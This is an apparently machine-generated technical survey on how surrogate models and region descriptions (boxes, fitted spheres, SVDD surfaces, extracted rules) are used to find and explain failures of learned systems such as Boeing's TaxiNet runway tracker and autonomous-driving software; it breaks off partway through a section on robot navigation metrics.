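# Explaining failures of safety-critical learned systems with surrogate models and region descriptions

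## What engineers need to know when a learned system fails

Surrogate models and region descriptions are two tools for studying the failures of machines that run partly on learned software, such as self-driving cars and aircraft autopilots. A surrogate model imitates a system or one of its components but is simpler or needs less computation. Engineers can train one to predict whether the system will pass a test they have not yet run. A region description is a short statement of the conditions under which the system is safe or unsafe, expressed as a shape, a rule, a formula or a sentence. Both tools help engineers find where a system fails. It is harder to say whether they also show why it fails and what to do about it.

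Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre line of a runway. A neural network uses pictures from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The aircraft reached the line and stayed near it in only 55% of the runs, and in 9% it left the runway. Some of the failures were hard to explain. TaxiNet did badly between two and three on a cloudless afternoon, even though the runway is bright and clear in the pictures then, and did very well at noon, when the light is stronger. The cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which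 enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon.

TaxiNet is a learned system, meaning that at least one of its components was trained on data. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* that programmers write the rules that govern ordinary software, whereas a learning process infers the rules from examples. When the network misjudges a position, there may therefore be no faulty line of code to find. The software may be doing what its training led it to do, rather than what its designers intended.

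Here, a failure is a run that violates a stated requirement, so the choice of requirement determines which runs count as failures. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. Because many tests began up to 8 m away from the line, Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement, giving the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m and requiring it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) evaluates a tracker of the same general design against a threshold of 40 feet, about 12 m. An aircraft that drifts 5 m off the line would meet that threshold but violate Boeing's requirement.

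Engineers usually want more than a verdict, and so they compute a margin: a number for how far a run is from violating the requirement, negative when it fails. Write *d(t)* for the aircraft's distance from the line in metres at time *t*. For Boeing's original requirement the margin is the smallest value of 1.5 − *d(t)* during the run. An aircraft that never strays beyond 0.9 m has a margin of 0.6, and one that strays to 4 m has a margin of −2.5. For the relaxed requirement, one computes that smallest value from each possible starting moment in the first ten seconds to the end of the run, and keeps the best:

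margin = max over *s* in [0, 10] of ( min over *t* ≥ *s* of (1.5 − *d(t)*) )

Input parameters are the named quantities that define a test. TaxiNet's tests had six: the aircraft's starting position along and across the runway, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. A safe region is a set of conditions under which the system meets its requirement, and the safety boundary separates safe conditions from unsafe ones.

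### What the explanation is for

What an engineer needs to know about the afternoon failures depends on the engineer's next task. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes developers, who need to debug a model, from regulators, who need to audit and certify it. Needs also differ within a single development team.

To find the cause of a failure, engineers need an explanation of its mechanism. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the shadow was the cause, so they simulated cloudless days at many different times, once as usual and once with the simulator's shadows switched off. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. Engineers need this kind of test, which changes the suspected cause, holds everything else fixed, and shows whether the failure goes away.

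Setting operating limits, the conditions under which a system may run (also known as its operational design domain), is a different task. He and Schumann concluded from their results that the tracker should operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. An operator can follow that rule without knowing about shadows, but the times must be accurate, and 2:30 p.m. may be too late. He and Schumann report that success drops after 2 p.m., and *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, places a sharp drop after 1 p.m.

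Engineers choosing training data need to know which conditions the existing data leaves out. The network that He and Schumann analysed had learned only from pictures taken at 9 a.m., which accounts for its trouble in both the dark early morning and the afternoon. They also analysed a training set of camera positions and found that it covered ordinary runs from the start of the runway but not an aircraft that joins it halfway down. Engineers can sometimes fill a gap without diagnosing the failure. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new pictures from varied times, weather and positions, which removed its dependence on the time of day and did not require knowing about the shadow.

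A runtime monitor is separate software that watches a running system and switches to a fallback when a condition is broken. Its conditions can refer only to signals that exist on board. In He and Schumann's design, these include the local time, the brightness of the camera image and the network's own estimates, but not the aircraft's true position, which is available only in the simulator. An explanation of a failure in terms of true position could therefore be correct, but the monitor couldn't use it. One of their conditions is that the aircraft must not be well to the right of the line and pointing further right for more than ten seconds. They also tolerate brief lapses, since a monitor that reacted to every one would raise too many false alarms.

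Sometimes a system fails because the test is unreasonable. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, studied an autopilot that must bring an aircraft to a desired altitude within 500 seconds. The rule they learned from the failing tests is that the autopilot fails if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot holds the nose steeply down and gives the engine almost no boost. According to the handbook for that type of aircraft, a climb needs a raised nose and enough throttle. No autopilot could have passed these tests, so engineers learn nothing about its design from the failures. Jodat and colleagues call such failures spurious, though they note that the rule can still help engineers build safeguards against a pilot's mistakes. Engineers can't recognise a spurious failure from test data alone, because they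 also need to know what the system's surroundings are supposed to be like. In this study, that knowledge came from a handbook in one case and from an expert in the other.

### One failure or many, one component or the whole system

An investigator studying a single crash wants to know why that run failed. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this task from more familiar causal modelling, which uses statistics from past experience to predict what will happen in general. They consider such modelling unsuitable for explaining a specific and possibly rare failure. Jodat and colleagues instead use rules to describe the conditions that lead to failures in general.

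Neither answer can replace the other. TaxiNet failed in dim early light, on clear afternoons and near an intersection about 1,450 m down the runway, where the markings disappear from view. If an aircraft veers off at the intersection on a clear afternoon, the run fits two of those patterns, and engineers cannot tell from the patterns alone which was responsible.

The two questions also require different evidence. Describing a pattern takes many runs, usually in a simulator, but after an incident in the field engineers may have only a recording. For heavy-vehicle software, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) presents a method that uses only the recording, because existing simulation-based tools need a scenario that engineers can replay.

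Engineers can also choose whether to explain the learned component or the system around it. He and Schumann compared two networks for their tracker. One was good overall but slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the line. The other did better on that side but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Both worked satisfactorily in the full system because the controller was robust enough to tolerate their errors. An engineer who studied only the networks would have found errors that did not lead to failures.

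A failure of the whole system does not by itself show that the network is at fault. To find the fault in TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true positions and reran the failing tests. Every test passed, which showed that the fault was in the network. Most systems are harder to separate into parts this way. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driving system calls each of its modules hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that every output affects what the sensors pick up next. When the car hits something, the original error may have occurred many steps earlier, in a different module.

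### Two senses of "surrogate"

The word "surrogate" has two meanings in this literature, and confusing them makes a method sound more explanatory than it is.

In engineering, a surrogate, or emulator, is a fast stand-in for a slow simulation. Ten values for each of TaxiNet's six input parameters make a million combinations. At three minutes per run, the time He and Schumann report for their tracker, testing them all one after another would take nearly six years. Engineers instead run the simulator at a limited number of points, train a model on the results and use its predictions everywhere else. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the saving is often several orders of magnitude.

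An emulator must be fast and accurate, but not necessarily intelligible. It may itself be a neural network or a large collection of decision trees. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) use "surrogate" only to mean an emulator. They warn that emulators obscure the relation between inputs and physical response and add their own uncertainty.

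In research on explaining machine learning, a surrogate is a readable approximation of an opaque model, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules that reproduces most of a neural network's outputs. Only this kind of surrogate is readable by construction. It is often inaccurate, because a model simple enough to read may be too simple to match the original.

Many methods use a surrogate model first and then a region description. Jodat and colleagues first use fast predictors to save on test runs. If a predicted verdict would hold even after allowing for the predictor's error, they skip the run; otherwise they execute the system and use the result to improve the predictor. They then train a rule learner on the collected tests and give the rules to an expert. He, Yu and colleagues likewise fit geometric shapes to their emulator's output, arguing that raw results in a space of many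 parameters are mostly unreadable. Each step is an approximation, so a neat final rule may contain errors from an emulator that its reader never sees.

Region descriptions have four main alternatives. Feature attribution scores each input's contribution to one output, for instance with Shapley values, and a heatmap shows such scores over the pixels of an image. Internal-feature analysis looks for units in the network, or patterns of activity among them, that accompany a failure. A counterfactual is a small change to a failing input that makes the system pass. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026), for example, alters throttle and brake signals to keep a simulated engine below its speed limit. A causal explanation, as Elimelech and colleagues define it, is a smallest set of circumstances, such as particular obstacles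 on a track, that is enough to reproduce the failure.

### Four tests of an explanation

These methods produce such different things that comparing them takes common standards. Four questions serve for that here.

Engineers need to know whether an explanation is true of the real system, because an explanation derived from a surrogate model describes the surrogate first. Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate model or region description matches the real system. For a region description, fidelity consists of coverage, the share of the truly safe (or truly failing) conditions that the description includes, and precision, the share of conditions inside the described region that behave as described. A very small safe region can have perfect precision and almost no coverage. Ghazal and colleagues use a learned model to guide their search but replay every candidate counterfactual in the simulator,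 which they treat as the source of truth. This is good practice, but it does not show how well the simulator matches real roads or runways.

A region description can be accurate without identifying the cause of a failure. At 8 a.m. TaxiNet performed much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it performed worse under the clear sky. The hour itself cannot be the cause; it is a proxy for light and shadow. A model described as causal may not identify a cause either. Ghazal and colleagues call their learned predictor a "causal model", but by their own description it captures correlations between test inputs and verdicts.

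Engineers need an explanation they can use. The autopilot rule could be checked because it referred to the throttle and the angle of the nose, which the aircraft's handbook also discusses. Other output may look helpful but not be. Shaw and colleagues cite a study by Parnin and Orso, which found that tools that rank pieces of code by how likely they are to be faulty do not always shorten the repair.

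Knowing why a system fails may not be enough to fix it. Fremont and colleagues knew that TaxiNet failed at a runway intersection because the intersection hid the markings. They took a retrained version that met the requirement in 82% of runs and trained it further, with extra pictures of the intersection added to its data. The success rate fell to 73%. When they added the same proportion of ordinary pictures instead, it rose to 85%.

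## Learning a cheap model of when the system fails

He and colleagues analysed the runway tracker with SYSAI, a testing framework from NASA's Ames Research Center. SYSAI builds a surrogate model during testing and uses each result to help choose the next run. In *SYSAI for System Health Management* (2024), He and Schumann contrast this with earlier work in which engineers generated every test case before running them as a batch. A batch can waste many runs on conditions where the outcome was never in doubt.

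### The testing loop

Engineers begin by choosing the input parameters and a range for each. This choice limits the later descriptions, which can't mention a condition that the tests held constant. If every test of the tracker had taken place at 9 a.m., the surrogate could not have shown that afternoons were dangerous. Parameters can also describe faults. In one experiment, He and colleagues varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image, and in another they moved a small black square around it to imitate dirt on the lens. *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis* (He, 2015) examines a neural-network flight controller that NASA had flown on an F-15. The controller had numerous settings, which a preliminary sensitivity analysis narrowed to five.

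The next step is to run a first batch of simulations spread across the parameter ranges. These runs are often chosen with a Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice. Bingham, Ranjan and Welch (2016), in *Design of Computer Experiments for Optimization, Estimation of Function Contours*, give a rule of thumb of ten runs per parameter. For TaxiNet's six parameters, that would be 60 runs, or three hours of simulation at three minutes per run.

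The engineers then fit the surrogate to the results. SYSAI accepts a pass or fail label, a single number or a whole time series. For the tracker, He and colleagues used the aircraft's greatest distance from the centre line during the run. Subtracting this distance from the permitted 40 feet gives the margin. With margins, the surrogate can distinguish a run that strays 39 feet from one that strays 5 feet, although both pass.

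The software then repeatedly scores many untested candidates with the surrogate, runs the simulator on the best one, adds the result to the data and updates the surrogate. The version by He stops when the estimated position and size of the safety boundary no longer change. The version by Bingham and colleagues stops when the surrogate predicts that even the best candidate would add little. Both stopping rules depend on the surrogate being roughly right, so the process can stop while a whole failure region remains undiscovered.

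### Dynamic regression trees

Many statisticians use a Gaussian process as the surrogate. It fits a surface through the results and gives every prediction a standard error, which is zero at inputs already run and grows with distance from them. Taddy, Gramacy and Polson (2009), in *Dynamic Trees for Learning and Design*, point out two drawbacks. The computation grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies the work by eight. The standard version also assumes that the output varies in the same way everywhere, which is a poor assumption near a sudden break, and a safety boundary can be such a break.

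Their alternative, which SYSAI uses, is the dynamic regression tree. A tree divides the parameter space into boxes with a series of yes-or-no questions. For the tracker, the first question might be whether the time is after 2 p.m., and the next whether the aircraft starts more than 5 m to the left of the line. Each box has its own simple model, which can be the average of the runs in the box, a linear function of the parameters or, for pass and fail labels, the proportion of each.

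When a new result arrives, the tree changes only around the box that contains it. The algorithm can leave the tree alone ("stay"), merge the box back into the larger one it came from ("prune") or split it in two ("grow"). It picks among these moves at random, favouring trees that fit the data well and penalising deep ones. Before the algorithm considers the data, the default probability of splitting a box *D* questions down is 0.95/(1 + *D*)², which is 95% for the whole space, 24% after one question and 11% after two.

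Different divisions may fit the same runs equally well, so a single tree would make the predictions look more certain than they are. The method therefore keeps many trees, 1,000 in some of Taddy and colleagues' examples. After each run, the algorithm duplicates the trees that predicted the result well, discards those that predicted it badly, and applies one of the three moves to each remaining tree. A prediction can be uncertain because a box within a tree holds few runs or very mixed results, or because the trees disagree about where the boxes should be.

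He et al. describe these trees as a type of Gaussian process model, but Taddy et al. developed them as a substitute for one that requires less computation. Taddy et al. also note that an individual tree is easy to interpret. A prediction averaged over a thousand trees loses that advantage, so SYSAI needs a separate step to fit geometric shapes to the boundary.

### Choosing runs near the safety boundary

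Two older strategies choose the next run by uncertainty alone. One tests the point where the prediction is least certain, and the other tests the point that would most reduce average uncertainty over the whole space. He considers both unsuitable for finding boundaries because they tend to explore thinly tested areas far from any boundary.

SYSAI loosely follows a criterion that Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis published in 2008. Call the threshold *a*, the unknown result of a candidate run *y*, the surrogate's prediction *ŷ* and its standard error *s*. Around the threshold lies a band of half-width *ε* = *αs*, where *α* is a constant such as 1.96. As Bingham and colleagues restate it, the improvement from a run is

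*I* = *ε*² − min{ (*y* − *a*)², *ε*² }

The improvement is largest, at *ε*², when the result falls exactly on the threshold, and it is zero when the result falls outside the band. Since nobody knows *y* before the run, the software computes the expected improvement, treating *y* as normally distributed around *ŷ*:

E[*I*] = [*ε*² − (*ŷ* − *a*)²] (Φ(*u*₂) − Φ(*u*₁)) + *s*² [*u*₂φ(*u*₂) − *u*₁φ(*u*₁) − Φ(*u*₂) + Φ(*u*₁)] + 2(*ŷ* − *a*)*s* (φ(*u*₂) − φ(*u*₁))

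Here *u*₁ = (*a* − *ŷ* − *ε*)/*s*, *u*₂ = (*a* − *ŷ* + *ε*)/*s*, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions.

Suppose the threshold is 40 feet and the surrogate predicts that the aircraft will stray 38 feet in one candidate run and 20 feet in another, each with a standard error of 4 feet. The band extends 7.84 feet on either side of the threshold. The expected improvement is about 44 for the first candidate and about 0.02 for the second, so the software runs the first. If the standard error of the second prediction were 12 feet instead, its expected improvement would be about 205 and the software would run the second candidate. The criterion favours points close to the predicted boundary, but it can also select a distant point where the surrogate's prediction is very uncertain.

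This works only if the standard errors are realistic. Bingham and colleagues give an example from a related task, finding the best site for a tidal turbine. After 20 runs, their surrogate predicted 123.5 megawatts at one site with a standard error of 5.67. The simulator returned 159.7, more than six standard errors away. The first 20 runs were all at sites where power changes gradually, so the surrogate had underestimated how sharply it could change elsewhere. In safety testing, the same mistake could give an undiscovered failure region an expected improvement near zero, and the loop would never test it.

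SYSAI's version of the criterion adds an approximation by applying the formula for normal distributions to trees, whose predictions are not normally distributed. *Global Fitting of the Response Surface via Estimating Multiple Contours* (2019), which extends the same criterion, notes that the idea works with surrogates other than Gaussian processes, but that the expectation may then have no exact formula. For pass and fail labels, SYSAI sets the threshold at a predicted success probability of 0.5.

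In He's two-dimensional test with a curved boundary, the method started from 126 random points and added 500. The version of expected improvement designed for boundaries followed the whole curve. Testing the least certain point left parts of the curve unexplored, as did a version of expected improvement not designed for boundaries. Random selection and reducing average uncertainty would have needed far more points to trace the curve.

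The method did less well on He's harder tests. When the artificial system had two circular boundaries, the method found one of them in all 25 repetitions but estimated the other correctly in only five. In five dimensions, with 1,000 added points, it missed the second sphere in all ten repetitions. Dividing each of five ranges into ten makes 100,000 cells, so a thousand runs leave about 99% of them empty. He concluded that five dimensions need considerably more data, and used 1,000 initial runs and 5,000 chosen ones for the F-15 controller.

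Statisticians are still improving methods for choosing runs, including when some parameters are categories, such as TaxiNet's cloud type. Shahrokhian and Deng (2025), in *Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments*, split the candidate runs into two groups, take the best from each, and choose between those two based on their uncertainty and closeness to the threshold. *Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2025) compares several criteria for choosing runs across 50 simulations. Choosing runs one at a time located the boundary more accurately than fixing them all in advance, but in one of the paper's two examples no single criterion was consistently the best.

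### Evolving situations and component errors together

SYSAI's boundary for the tracker describes the conditions around a particular system. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) look for a boundary that also involves the learned component's behaviour. For example, a car's object detector may mistake an animal for a pedestrian, but there is no hazard if the car still stops. Engineers therefore need to know which detector errors are dangerous in which situations.

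The MLCSHE method searches for combinations of a driving scenario and a sequence of detector outputs. It generates the outputs rather than taking them from a real detector. For each detected object, it chooses a type, a starting position and an end position, then fills in the positions between them. In early trials, the search chose the position at every step, which made objects wander unrealistically.

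Scenarios and detector outputs evolve as two separate populations. Neither a scenario nor a set of outputs can be dangerous alone, so the algorithm scores pairs made of one member from each population. It then recombines the best-scoring members within each population and adds random changes to produce the next generation. This turns one search over a very large space into two searches over smaller ones.

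The score reflects how close a pair is to a probabilistic boundary. Pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA move at random, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. Sharifi and colleagues call a region unsafe if the share of failures in it exceeds a level set by an expert, such as 5%. They estimate this share from the tests already run nearby, with a confidence interval. The interval matters when there are few runs, because one failure in 20 nearby tests gives an estimate of 5% but a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. When the simulator is random, a boundary at a success probability of 0.5, as in He's method, would include conditions in which almost half the runs fail.

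Sharifi and colleagues tested MLCSHE on Pylot, an open-source driving system. With reasonable settings, it found significantly more distinct boundary regions than a standard genetic algorithm or random search, and found them faster. Because the results do not depend on a particular detector, they remain valid after engineers retrain the detector. Some of the invented errors may never occur in practice, but Sharifi and colleagues accept this because a runtime monitor would never encounter those cases.

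Such a boundary comes closer to describing a mechanism than a rule about the weather does, because it connects particular detector errors to collisions. It does not explain why a detector would make those errors.

### Better at finding failures, but no easier to read

Some surrogates have the narrower purpose of finding as many failures as possible within a limited number of runs. SAMOTA uses Gaussian processes, polynomials and similar classical models to guide tests of driving systems. INDAGO (Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) tests reinforcement learning agents, which are controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. It trains a small neural network on the agent's training log to predict from the starting conditions whether a run will fail. It then searches for starting conditions with a high predicted chance of failure.

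*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the same log than INDAGO, which uses only the starting conditions and the final verdict. It trains a world model on the log's record of what the agent observed and did at every step. This model is a neural network that predicts how a situation develops from one moment to the next. Given new starting conditions, it predicts the agent's first action, the resulting state, the next action and so on, without running the simulator or the agent. At each step it also estimates the probability that the run ends there and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. DreamTest combines these estimates into a score, averages it over several predicted runs, and submits only the most promising conditions to the real simulator.

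Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs per task and repeated the experiment ten times. They did not count exact repeats of failures already in the log. The table shows the average number of new failures found by the best combination of DreamTest with a search method and by its strongest competitor.

| Task | DreamTest | Strongest competitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
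| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Driving around a track | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% |

The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). On the parking task, random testing found an average of only 0.5 failures in 50 runs.

These results show that DreamTest is useful for choosing where to test next, but its predictions would describe the unsafe region poorly. When Xu and colleagues ranked 3,000 fresh candidates and ran the top 50, only 13% were new failures in the parking task, 24% in the driving task and 43% in the humanoid task. They use the scores only to rank candidates, not as probabilities of failure.

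The training log also doesn't fully reflect how the finished agent behaves, because the agent may have improved since a failure was recorded. Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 parking tests with the final agent. 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures, which reduced the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. A surrogate trained on such a log therefore partly models earlier, less capable versions of the system.

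A surrogate can also find more failures without making better predictions. *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis (Montero González, 2025), replaced INDAGO's network with one that represents uncertainty in its own weights. The new surrogate found 27.8% more failures in the parking task, although two standard measures of its predictions showed no significant improvement. In the driving task, Xu and colleagues found that when DreamTest was combined with a genetic search, 33 of the roughly 37 failures per trial were exact repeats of failures the search had started from. Less accurate surrogates covered more kinds of failure in that task, possibly because their noisier scores let the search move away from known cases.

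DreamTest explains little by itself. It outputs a list of starting conditions that lead to failure, but the reasons for ranking them highly are spread across the weights of a neural network as opaque as the agent. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues removed the step-by-step prediction and scored the starting conditions directly. Ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.39 to 0.18 for driving but only from 0.210 to 0.205 for the humanoid. Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanoid's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, whereas a driving failure depends on how the car and road interact along the way. If so, a rule about starting conditions could explain more about the humanoid's falls than about the car's crashes.

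Engineers could in principle inspect the predicted runs to see how a failure develops. They would have to check the runs against the simulator, because the world model sometimes predicts that a car keeps driving past the point where it crashes in the simulator. Xu and colleagues leave turning predicted runs into readable failure reports to future work. For now, engineers have to study the failures themselves or train a rule learner on the results, as Jodat and colleagues did.

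### Readable copies of the controller

Engineers can build a readable surrogate of the controller instead of predicting the outcome of a run. They record what the controller does in many situations and train a decision tree to make the same choices.

A well-known method of this kind is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. A tree trained only on recordings of a neural network tends to go wrong after its first mistake, because the mistake leads to situations that the recordings do not contain. VIPER therefore lets the tree take control, records what the network would have done in the situations that arise, and retrains the tree with these examples added. It gives most weight to situations where, by the network's own estimates, a bad choice would do the most harm. Bastani and colleagues then proved properties of the resulting trees, including that one would never lose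 a simplified version of the video game Pong. Such a proof applies only to the tree, so it is useful if the tree replaces the network but guarantees nothing about a network that stays in service.

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, used a tree only for explanation. They worked with two uncrewed boats on the Charles River in Boston. The boats' software switches between six behaviours, such as surveying an area, travelling to the next point and avoiding an obstacle. The tree predicts the current behaviour from five facts, including the current objective and whether the boat has found an obstacle. A text generator then turns the prediction and the facts that contributed to it into a sentence for the operator. The part of the software that the tree imitates is deterministic, so this was an easier test than imitating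 a neural network.

The tree had at most 15 end points and was about 90% accurate on data from ten simulated missions, which was similar to the accuracy of more complex models. In a trial with the real boats, it was 99% accurate. The trial was probably easier because it left out holding position, a behaviour the tree had sometimes confused with others in simulation. In all its errors in the trial, the tree confused travelling and surveying. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that their data lack an internal variable that marks the change from one to the other. The same weakness produced a false explanation in one of their four worked examples, in which the boat had already begun its survey. A tree with high average accuracy can therefore still be wrong when behaviour changes, which is when an operator is most likely to want an explanation.

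Small disagreements can matter even more when a controller acts many times per run. The tracker processes 1,500 images in one of He and colleagues' runs, so a tree that matched 99% of its steering decisions would still differ about 15 times. Those differences might be harmless or might include the turn that takes the aircraft off the runway, and the accuracy figure alone does not distinguish these cases. One check is to let the tree steer in the simulator and see whether it fails under the same conditions as the original.

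Even a perfect copy of the decisions would not show their consequences. Not every error leads to a failure, as the two tracker networks showed. A tree could reproduce every one of TaxiNet's afternoon swerves without indicating that any of them was dangerous. An engineer could use the tree to see which action follows from which input, but would still need to run the whole system to learn which actions lead to failure.

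## Describing safe and unsafe regions as shapes, rules and words

A surrogate model may predict the outcome of any run, but engineers can't put a thousand averaged regression trees into an operating manual. They need a statement short enough to read. Shortening the description usually moves the safety boundary, which reduces coverage, precision or both.

### Boxes, balls and fitted shapes

The simplest description is a box, which gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. He and Schumann's rule that the runway tracker should operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. is a box with one parameter. Operators can check the limits one at a time, because no limit depends on the value of another parameter. In reality, the limits often depend on each other. An aircraft that starts to the left of the line can presumably tolerate pointing right better than pointing further left, but a box that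 permits starting left and permits pointing left also permits both at once.

The cost of this simplicity grows with the number of parameters. Suppose the safe region is a ball of radius 1 in *d* parameters, all measured on comparable scales. The largest box that fits inside is a cube with its corners on the surface. Its diagonal is 2, so each side is 2/√*d*, and it covers this share of the ball:

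coverage = (2/√*d*)^*d* / *V*, where *V* = π^(*d*/2) / Γ(*d*/2 + 1)

*V* is the volume of the ball, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The smallest box that encloses the ball has sides of length 2. If all conditions are equally likely, the box's precision is *V*/2^*d*.

| Parameters | Coverage of the largest box inside the ball | Precision of the smallest box around it |
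|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 5 | 11% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With ten parameters, the inner box contains only safe conditions but leaves out 99.6% of the safe ones. The outer box includes every safe condition, but only about one in 400 of the conditions inside it is safe. These figures assume that the safe region is a perfect ball, which few real ones are. A box can describe a box-shaped region exactly, but the calculation shows how poorly it can fit a rounded one.

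An ellipsoid can stretch and tilt, so it can represent a trade-off between starting position and heading, but it takes more numbers to describe. In a space of five parameters, a ball takes 6 numbers, a box 10 and a tilted ellipsoid 20. With ten parameters, the ellipsoid takes 65, and few readers could tell from them which conditions it allows.

SYSAI fits shapes whose type engineers choose in advance. For a sphere, the software finds a centre *c* and a radius *r*. A simple way is to collect points *b*ᵢ where the surrogate predicts the boundary and minimise the sum of (‖*b*ᵢ − *c*‖ − *r*)², the squared distances between the points and the sphere. The result is a compact formula that smooths over small errors in the surrogate. The formula can be wrong where there are no points, because a sphere fitted to one side of a boundary also puts a boundary on the other side, even if nobody has tested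 there. Fitting also can't recover a boundary that the testing loop missed, such as the second sphere in He's five-dimensional experiments.

### Enclosing surfaces and the rules drawn from them

Engineers who don't know what shape to expect can let the data determine it. Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball that holds the safe runs and keeps out the unsafe ones. Carlevaro and Mongelli, in *A New SVDD Approach to Reliable and Explainable AI*, adapt it to finding safe regions. With *a* for the centre and *R* for the radius, the method minimises

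*R*² + *C*₁ Σ *ξ*ᵢ + *C*₂ Σ *ξ*ⱼ

subject to ‖*x*ᵢ − *a*‖² ≤ *R*² + *ξ*ᵢ for each safe run *x*ᵢ and ‖*x*ⱼ − *a*‖² ≥ *R*² − *ξ*ⱼ for each unsafe run *x*ⱼ. Each *ξ* is zero or positive and measures how far a run lies on the wrong side of the surface. The constants *C*₁ and *C*₂ set the penalties for excluding safe runs and admitting unsafe ones.

A plain ball would be as rigid as a fitted sphere, so the method replaces the products between pairs of runs with a kernel, a function that measures their similarity. This is equivalent to drawing the ball in a transformed space, which produces a curved outline in the original parameters. A wide kernel gives an outline close to an ordinary sphere, while a narrow one follows individual runs too closely and describes the sample rather than the system.

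Including an unsafe condition in the safe region is usually worse than excluding a safe one, so Carlevaro and Mongelli offer two ways to tighten the region. The simpler one shrinks the radius until almost no unsafe test points remain inside. The other repeatedly fits a new surface to the points inside the old one. Refitting worked better in their experiment on network traffic because the surface could bend around unwanted points instead of contracting everywhere. They describe the goal as zero statistical error, meaning no errors on the available data. This is weaker than a proof and differs from the statistical guarantees that other methods provide for a region.

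The resulting surface is accurate but hard to read. To turn it into rules, Carlevaro and Mongelli generate new points close to the surface, label each by the side it falls on, and train a rule learner on these labels. Most of the learner's examples therefore come from where the decision is difficult. Any error in the surface carries over to the rules.

Their simplest example is an oscillator with two variables, governed by *x*₁′ = −*x*₂ and *x*₂′ = *x*₁ + (*x*₁² − 1)*x*₂. From some starting points it settles down, and from others it runs away. On 300,000 labelled points, the surface admitted no unstable ones and misclassified only 1.5% of the total, all of them stable points that it left out. Of the rules for safe points, the one that applied most widely was:

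−1.6 < *x*₁ ≤ 1.2 and −1.8 < *x*₂ ≤ 1.8

This rule describes a box, but the safe region is slanted and curved, so some of the box's corners lie outside it. The point *x*₁ = −1.5, *x*₂ = 1.7 satisfies the rule, but the equations give *x*₁′ = −1.7 and *x*₂′ = 0.625 there, so both variables move further from zero and the system diverges. Carlevaro and Mongelli report almost no false positives for the rules as a set, but an engineer who remembered only the main rule would wrongly classify this point as safe. They also note that matching a complicated surface may take a large number of rectangles, and the description is then no longer short.

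### A shorter rule that arrives too late

A different choice of parameters can make the rules much shorter. In *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 simulations of 20 small robots whose paths cross in the middle of an open space. They counted a run as safe if there were no collisions. Earlier work described the safe region by the robots' settings, such as the distance they try to keep from each other. Toscano-Duran and colleagues instead measured how evenly the robots were spread out.

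Their measure, persistent entropy, starts from the robots' positions at one moment. Imagine linking any two robots closer than some distance, and then gradually increasing that distance. Separate groups merge until all the robots are connected. The software records how long each group lasts before it merges, converts these lengths into shares *p*ᵢ of their total, and computes

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

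Entropy is highest when the lengths are equal, meaning the robots are evenly spaced. Five equal lengths give 1.61, while lengths of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 8 give 1.25. Four statistics then summarise the whole run: the mean and median entropy and two measures of how much it varied.

Toscano-Duran and colleagues trained a classifier on these statistics and shifted its boundary towards the safe side, using two alternative statistical methods to limit errors. They then extracted rules with Anchors, a tool that looks for simple conditions under which a classifier's answer rarely changes. To judge the rules, they used two formulas:

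coverage = TP / (TP + FN)

error = FP / (FP + TN)

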